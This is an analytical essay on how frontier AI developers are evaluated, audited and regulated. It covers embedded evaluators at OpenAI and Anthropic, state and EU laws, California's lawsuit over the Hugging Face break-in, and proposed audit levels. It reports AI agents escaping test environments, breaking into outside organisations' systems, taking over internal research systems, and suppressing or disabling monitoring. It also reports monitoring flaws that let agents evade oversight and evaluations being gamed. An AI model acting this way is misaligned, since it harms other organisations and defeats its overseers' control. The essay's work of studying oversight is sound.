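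Accenture is still a defensible choice because it is large and has many other clients, so losing one would hurt it less than it would hurt a small firm. It also plans to evaluate other developers' models. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. The arrangement would be easier to trust if Anthropic gave up its right of approval, or if a second evaluator with no business ties could re-check some of Faculty's results.

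ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic has promised to add other evaluators. By early October, METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It says it is paying Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent.

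The Forum's ban on pay that depends on findings wouldn't be enough to make this arrangement safe. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to give plants clean reports even without a bonus, because the plants would choose their next auditor. Anthropic would have similar influence over Accenture if it alone decided whether to renew the work. A pooled fund would help most if the fund, or someone else outside the company, also chose the evaluator.

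Some evaluators refuse payment. METR takes none for any of its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation.

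These rules cover money but not evaluators' dependence on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer might not invite a non-profit back after it publishes a harsh report, even if the non-profit keeps its donors.

### The dispute over OpenAI's access terms

Critics found OpenAI's November terms much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She values these conversations because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve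 OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Mother Jones adds that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say over much of what they can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the magazine describes largely match those that Transluce and Apollo published.

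OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen those that matter most for judging its safety claims.

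The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access. Transluce says so itself, although it expects a second assessment in early 2027 to go deeper. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker than it sounds because, although the field has no settled standards, the Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier. OpenAI could have adopted them or explained why it wouldn't.

OpenAI's terms meet some of those conditions. The company chose several organisations with different expertise. Transluce has a direct route to a board committee and has editorial control, subject to the redactions and the ban on internal-only results. But the Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests, while OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. Transluce's chief executive had signed the Forum's letter, so his organisation accepted less than he had called for.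 That may have been a sensible way to start, or a sign that evaluators have little bargaining power on their own.

The new arrangements are still a large improvement on earlier ones. Six people from Apollo working for four months is 24 person-months, while the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18 person-days on site. As Mowshowitz argues, one can be glad OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and still point out that it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

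Access to internal messages is a harder question than access to staff. Messages can show what employees thought before they knew an outsider would read them. They might show, for instance, why on-call staff let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June despite a security alert. But they also contain personal and legal matters, and employees who expected outsiders to read everything would probably move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Limiting searches to an agreed incident or decision would avoid much of this.

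### The dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on staff conversations look more serious because OpenAI fired three safety employees that autumn. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

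OpenAI has responded publicly on access by saying that the relationships will deepen. WXPR reports the dismissals but gives no reason for them from either side. Korbak worked with outsiders and later voiced criticism, but this doesn't show that OpenAI fired him for either.

The dismissals could still make staff more cautious. An employee deciding whether to tell Apollo about a problem doesn't know why Korbak lost his job, but does know that he had worked closely with outside investigators. The attestation rule adds to the risk of speaking up, because when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a fact, managers may be able to guess who mentioned it, especially if only a few people knew it and OpenAI chose whom Apollo could interview.

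The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. Promising not to punish those employees, and giving them a way to complain to the board committee, would be an easy improvement. Evaluators could also ask several people about the same subject before requesting an attestation, which would make the original source harder to identify.

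### Results so far

In an early trial of embedded evaluation, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The trial ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and was separate from the Hugging Face investigation. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring or security limits, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

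OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is an improvement.

OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. If so, two outsiders led it to make specific repairs within a few months, which is more direct evidence of a benefit than the Hugging Face investigation provided. But METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. They had also examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it then, so its own staff might have found some of the same faults.

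OpenAI's November agreements are too recent to show any effect on its behaviour. Transluce planned to start only in December, and Apollo's assessment will take four months. METR has provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again, which could provide an early test. If OpenAI lets METR retest the weaknesses from the summer, METR can find out whether the repairs work.

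## Laws that put published AI safety frameworks under enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic can largely set the terms for their embedded evaluators because no law in force requires them to admit any. They have less freedom with their safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, made it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. The law firm Jenner & Block calls it the first US law to regulate frontier developers. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, and the European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act.

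| | Must the developer publish a framework? | Must it follow the framework? | Who can check, and how | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | The attorney general can investigate and sue; no routine audits | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | A new state office collects information; the attorney general can sue | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Independent auditors check large frontier developers every year | Audits start in 2028 |
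| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Companies that sign the Code send one to the European Commission; the public may see only a summary | Signatories promise to; the Act's own duties bind everyone | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and order changes | Duties from August 2025, Commission's powers from August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | The institute tests models that developers agree to share | 2023 |

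California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute has no power to issue fines.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, compared the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a statute, but it leaves open who checks whether a company has done what its framework promises.

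### California lets companies write the rules

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of the risk assessments they did under the framework. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any.

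SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the company. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune. A company can also change its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore didn't prevent Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its pledge to pause development.

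OpenAI faced its first accusation under the law within six weeks. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to Fortune (2026).

A second set of allegations, from September, is easier for outsiders to assess. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the framework commits the company to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons (such as biological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier determines the safeguards. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers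 for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had assessed all three models under the older framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that had drawn public attention in July because of OpenAI's own agents.

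The missing tiers don't prove a breach, because OpenAI may have assigned them privately. But that might not satisfy SB 53, which counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk and requires a public summary of any assessment of such risks made under the framework. OpenAI should probably have summarised any such assessment in the system cards, and if it didn't do one, it seems to have broken its own rule.

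The Midas Project found this possible breach using only published documents, so even a law without inspectors can make some promises easier to enforce. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

Although OpenAI disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face, the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report that Constantin (2026) cites in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

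The statute requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents can steal credentials and break into another company's servers without clearly meeting either definition.

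In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, although it had opposed the law before it passed. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls.

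The first proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It wouldn't cover what happened on 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems, because no other organisation was attacked. An agent that can take over its developer's systems may be at least as dangerous as one that steals data from another organisation, so a duty to report incidents should include both. OpenAI's second proposal might prevent some internal attacks by improving security, but the state would still need another way to learn of any that happened.

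### Audit clauses that lawmakers removed

Both California and New York considered compulsory audits. A summer 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before the final vote. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on how people would use them.

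The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required yearly outside audits, but legislators dropped them before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

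The main argument for the audit clauses was that a duty to follow a framework is hard to enforce when only the company knows whether it has complied. Opponents objected that the field had no settled standards and few qualified auditors, so companies would have to pay for reports of doubtful value and reveal their secrets to outsiders. This objection had some merit in 2025. California's draft partly addressed it by delaying the audit requirement until 2030, which would have given auditors more than four years to prepare.

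Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A developer usually has one framework and releases the same models in every state, so an audit for Illinois could also reveal breaches relevant to enforcement in California. As in Gujarat, how much the audits reveal will depend partly on who selects and pays the auditors.

Two other California bills from 2025 concerned AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, proposed a public registry in which auditors would have to enrol and a way for people to report misconduct. A registry would help buyers avoid auditors with a bad record, but it wouldn't remove auditors' incentive to please their clients.

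SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have rewarded companies for accepting outside checks, which none of the other laws does. But if developers could have chosen between certifiers, they would have had a reason to pick the least demanding one, and an injured person could have lost a lawsuit because of a careless certificate.

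There is no federal equivalent of these laws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) notes that a comprehensive AI regulation bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

### The EU's voluntary code and compulsory duties

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

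The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice that explains in more detail how to meet them. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Refusing to sign saves a company little work, because it must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

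Signatories must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also send a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. This is closer to an audit requirement than anything in SB 53, but the second exception could be important because few organisations do this work.

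OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out. OpenAI seems to have written one document to satisfy both the EU and California. A European duty can therefore become enforceable in California once a company copies it into its published framework.

The Code would also have suited July's break-in better. It requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role, even if nobody is hurt. One of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a public product. It is less clear whether the requirement applies to the other, a research model that OpenAI had never offered in Europe.

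For the first year the AI Office said it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties in several steps:

1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code.
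3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer for breaking the rules, for giving false or incomplete information, or for refusing access.

The last power matters because a developer can't safely ignore a request for evidence, whereas Apollo Research can only report that OpenAI refused one. The Act's articles on these powers don't mention surprise visits to a developer's offices, however. The Commission could more easily establish what a model can do than whether a manager told staff to shorten a test. It has had these powers only since August, too recently to judge their effect on developers.

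### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has none of these powers. Developers give it access voluntarily and were slow to do so at first.

Cooperation has since produced some useful results. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Companies have good reason to accept this help, because the institute employs specialists they might struggle to hire, and a weakness does less damage if the institute reports it privately before criminals find it.

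Voluntary access may even be better for difficult technical work, since engineers can talk freely to someone who isn't collecting evidence for a fine. But the institute mostly evaluates models and safeguards. It has no right to see the records that would show whether a company kept its promises, and a developer that expected embarrassing results could refuse a test or offer too little time for one. The EU's powers are more useful in those cases. Specialists could test by agreement, with a regulator stepping in when a company refuses.

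### What the largest fine could deter

A developer gains by breaking a promise when the saving exceeds the chance of being caught times the loss from exposure (S > q × d × P). In the invented example from the first section, a developer saved $20 million by skipping tests and had a 20% chance of being caught.

Suppose this developer had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and the EU's rules required the tests. The maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $600 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected loss would be 0.2 × $600 million = $120 million. That is six times the $20 million saved by skipping the tests, so the developer should run them. A chance of just over 3.3% would be enough to deter it ($20 million ÷ $600 million).

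At California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove more than 100 violations in one case before the penalties alone deterred the developer. The Midas Project's September allegations concern three releases with four missing tiers each, so the penalties would total at most $12 million even if a court counted every missing tier as a separate violation.

The EU fine deters less if the developer doesn't expect the maximum. With a fine a tenth as large, $60 million, the expected loss falls to $12 million and skipping the tests saves money again. A regulator that has never fined an AI developer under these rules can't expect companies to assume they would be fined the maximum. Its first few decisions will probably affect P more than the statutory maximum does.

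### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The case could show whether a developer is liable when its public statements about safety don't match its conduct. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The California Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company instead removed safeguards for those tests, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into other organisations' systems, including foreign government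 databases with sensitive health information.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from OpenAI. The company admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It had also published the warning signs from May and June. The state should therefore have little trouble showing that the monitoring had gaps, but it will be harder to show that particular public statements were misleading when OpenAI made them.

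IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the state's two legal grounds. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI violated it through its safety claims and its agents' intrusions. The attorney general generally needs to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that a particular customer relied on it. OpenAI could argue that its statements were too general to be promises.

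A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so the state could also bring it against a developer that had published nothing. California cities and counties used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But lead paint was already in people's homes, while much of the danger here is what future agents might do, so the court will have to weigh a risk that is hard to measure.

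The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the state can treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state evidently didn't need a special AI statute to bring the case, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident would have made it an awkward basis for a case about Hugging Face.

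OpenAI has so far responded through the press. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single the company out over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the technical and independent reports on the attack, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. NPR confirms that Anthropic and Meta have found similar intrusions by their own systems. Those intrusions may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals, but they don't refute the charge that its statements were misleading. Its later improvements don't refute that charge either, though they could persuade a judge to order fewer changes.

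### What the state learned, and what it asks for

Bonta's office began a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information.

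If the state's description is right, METR and Redwood Research got much more by invitation than the state did, since OpenAI showed them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. A company being sued has reasons to give its opponent as little as possible. The state can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and its lawyers need to know which records to ask for. So the legal power to demand evidence is a poor substitute for inspectors who already know how the company works.

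During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly, and more than outside researchers had found on their own. The total is a poor guide to severity, because a brief escape that harmed nobody could count as much as a break-in that lasted more than two days. These are also cases that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, a difference Bonta blurred when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

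The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of them, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial amount for OpenAI.

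The penalties could be very large if a court counted violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising. The courts counted individual marketing communications as violations, which produced more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a court counted each time OpenAI's safety claims reached a customer, the total could be far higher than the maximum penalty for a few violations of SB 53.

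A court order might change OpenAI's behaviour more than a financial penalty would. A judge could require specific safeguards during testing and punish the company for disobeying. Companies that settle such cases sometimes accept an outside monitor. A monitor at OpenAI would have a legal right of access, which no embedded evaluator there has now.

The suit could also make developers less open. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research OpenAI published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers will notice that these voluntary reports ended up in a complaint. New York employers have a similar reason to keep a bad hiring audit to themselves. A law requiring every developer to report such incidents would weaken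 the incentive to stay silent, because doing so would be illegal.

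## The proposal for regular audits of AI developers, and the objections to it

Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Two papers describe in detail how regular checks could work. Homewood and colleagues propose a review of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues propose an audit of the whole company, which would also compare its practices with laws and industry standards.

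### A review against the developer's own framework

No type of firm has all the skills that a compliance review needs. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to run these reviews and protect confidential material, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege may protect their findings, but it would also make it harder for the public to learn about them. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that a Big Four firm lead the review and, in all but the lightest version, bring in AI specialists.

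The evidence could come from four levels of the company. Board minutes and organisation charts show who is officially responsible for safety. Internal reports and approval emails show whether the procedures exist. Interviews and message threads show how staff work in practice. Test results, system logs and the models themselves let the reviewer check technical claims directly. Each further level costs more to examine and exposes more secrets, but a reviewer who sees only minutes and charts can confirm that the company has a safety officer without knowing whether anyone listens to that officer.

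The reviewer also has to turn the framework's prose into criteria that can be checked. The easiest way is to grade each promise as written, but this leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement. A more exact way is to break each promise into controls, which are specific procedures that either exist or don't. Suppose a developer promises that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, will stay accurate after release. The controls might be that two named employees monitor the safety case and that the team meets about it after every release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls. Testing controls has the same weakness as the voluntary checks under Responsible Care, because a company can hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case.

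Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions:

| | Light | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation group | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level documents and interviews with executives | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also message threads, logs, test results and models |
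| Method | Grade the promises as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Who sees the result | The public learns that a review took place | The public gets the overall result; governments, industry bodies and business customers get a summary | The public gets the summary; the other groups get more detail |
| After a breach | No delay to any work | The company delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas | The same, for more areas |
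| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

They think a leading developer could manage the light or middle version in its first review. The light version would achieve little, because the company would pick the date, show the reviewer its least revealing documents, keep the result private and carry on as before. In the inequality S > q × d × P, both the chance of detection (d) and the loss from exposure (P) would stay close to zero. The middle version is the weakest one that seems worth paying for.

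If audits happen on a known date each year, staff can also behave unusually well for just a few weeks. Reviews before a major release would make this habit useful, since staff would be most careful when the risk was highest. Companies are likely to resist this timing because a bad result could delay the release.

### An audit of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues worry that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. An auditor might test the public chatbot while staff use a less restricted model internally, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. The company might relax a filter the day after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still help when other software splits the task into harmless-looking steps. Protecting the product does little good if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded research server.

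They therefore want auditors to examine the models, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how the company makes decisions. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Audits would still vary in depth, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss a "Volkswagen problem" in AI, which is how to make safety evaluations proof against deception. The name refers to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions only when they detected an official test.

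| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor assumes about deception | What a good result supports | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
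| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, sample logs, decision records, staff interviews | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are typical | The company followed its procedures in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Every model, relevant internal messages, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company is very unlikely to be hiding a major training run or a serious safety gap | Several million dollars a year |
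| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company may be trying hard to deceive | The auditor can rule out significant deception, apart from methods nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues admit that the cost estimates are very rough. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

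They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, perhaps those within three months of the best. They leave open which companies should eventually reach the two highest levels, but want the leaders to begin pilots. They think AAL-4 might one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

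AAL-2 is a more useful target than AAL-1 for checking safety frameworks. An auditor at AAL-1 can notice that a company's documents contradict its policy, but can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, though OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

At every level, an auditor's conclusion should lapse when the facts behind it change. An auditor might state, for example, that the conclusion holds only for a particular version of a model with particular filters. If the company replaces the filters, the conclusion lapses until someone has checked the new ones.

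Some of the people behind this proposal could benefit from it. Brundage runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain influence or work. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million from funders including the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could use audits to price its policies. Employees of leading AI companies have also donated. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute isn't exactly trying to become an auditor, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

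### The developers' position, and internal audit

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses. Outsiders can confirm the results of a developer's own tests, for instance by repeating one in which a model narrowly stayed below a dangerous threshold. They can also test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

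The Forum's report doesn't cover regulatory compliance or broader AI auditing, so it doesn't directly answer either proposal. But it differs from Brundage and colleagues on who should be in control. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look, and give them only the information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, widen an audit when they find something worrying, and draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company refuses access without a good reason.

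The developers' approach makes sense for improving a test, because a company usually knows where it needs help. But it works badly for checking whether the company has broken a promise, because the company could leave out the evidence that would show it.

The Forum also argues that outsiders can't replace internal safety work, because internal teams know their own systems much better. This is the best argument for internal audit, in which employees who don't work on the product check those who do. An internal auditor is there all year, can read sensitive material without creating a new risk of leaks, and already knows things that an outside auditor could spend weeks learning, such as which records exist.

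An internal auditor's salary and promotion depend on the company. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal teams independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Even a frank internal auditor can report a problem only to managers or the board, who may want the release to go ahead.

Homewood and colleagues think internal and outside reviews complement each other, and suggest doing the internal one first so that the company can fix obvious problems cheaply. Outsiders could then repeat a random sample of the internal auditors' checks. If the results matched, the outsiders could rely on more of the internal work and spend their time on the riskiest areas. The company would have to keep its original findings, or it could correct the records before the outsiders arrived.

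### Leaks, cost and delay

An auditor who checks how a developer protects its model weights learns information that would be valuable to someone trying to steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count isn't specific to reviewers, so it is weak evidence of the risk from a careful audit, but it shows that outside access can do harm.

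An auditor can verify a lot without taking anything away, which is the best reply to the objection that audits could leak a company's secrets. For example, an auditor can check who is able to copy a model's weights by reading the access records, without needing the weights themselves. The company can keep sensitive papers in a reading room, record every file the auditor opens, and divide the most sensitive material among several people. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security, and such a review can find a weakness before a thief does. Some risk remains, especially that an auditor will remember a valuable research idea and later join a rival. That risk is a reason to vet auditors and restrict which jobs they can take next, but it isn't a good reason to keep them out.

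Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. For a company with yearly sales of $20 billion, a $1 million audit would cost 0.005% of sales. Staff time would add to the cost, and the total would be a larger share of a small developer's sales.

Delaying a release can cost much more than the audit fee. Suppose the same company expects a new model to raise its sales by 5%, which is $1 billion a year, or about $19 million a week. If an audit holds up the release by one week, the postponed sales are worth 19 times the auditor's fee. A yearly review that isn't tied to a release avoids most of this cost, but it can't stop a dangerous release. As a compromise, the company could state in advance which failures would delay a release, so that minor paperwork errors don't hold up a product.

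Careful developers would also be at a disadvantage if they accepted audits and their rivals didn't. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every frontier developer to take part, which probably requires a law. They also suggest that governments start by buying AI for health and defence only from audited companies. This would put pressure only on developers that sell to governments.

### Too few auditors, and no agreed standard

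The Frontier Model Forum is right that few organisations can do this work, but there are also few developers to audit. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes 24 person-months. One assessment of that size a year for each of the twelve companies that had a safety framework in May 2025 would take 288 person-months, or 24 people working full-time. Auditing whole companies might take five times as many people, which is still only 120.

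The harder problem is finding people with rare skills who don't have a conflict of interest. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that would need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let specialists who own shares take part if they disclose them. They also suggest training academic researchers and accrediting auditors by specialty.

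Demand for auditors could still grow faster than supply. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some people read the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice as implying a need for independent auditors. If a law required thorough audits before enough people could do them, auditors might cut corners, as many did in Gujarat. Phasing in the deeper levels of audit would reduce this risk.

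The lack of an agreed standard is a stronger objection to some audits than to others. A compliance review can begin without an industry standard, because it checks whether the developer follows its own framework. But judging whether that framework is strict enough requires a view on how much risk is acceptable, and experts disagree about that. The Forum points out that assessors also design their tests differently, which makes results hard to compare.

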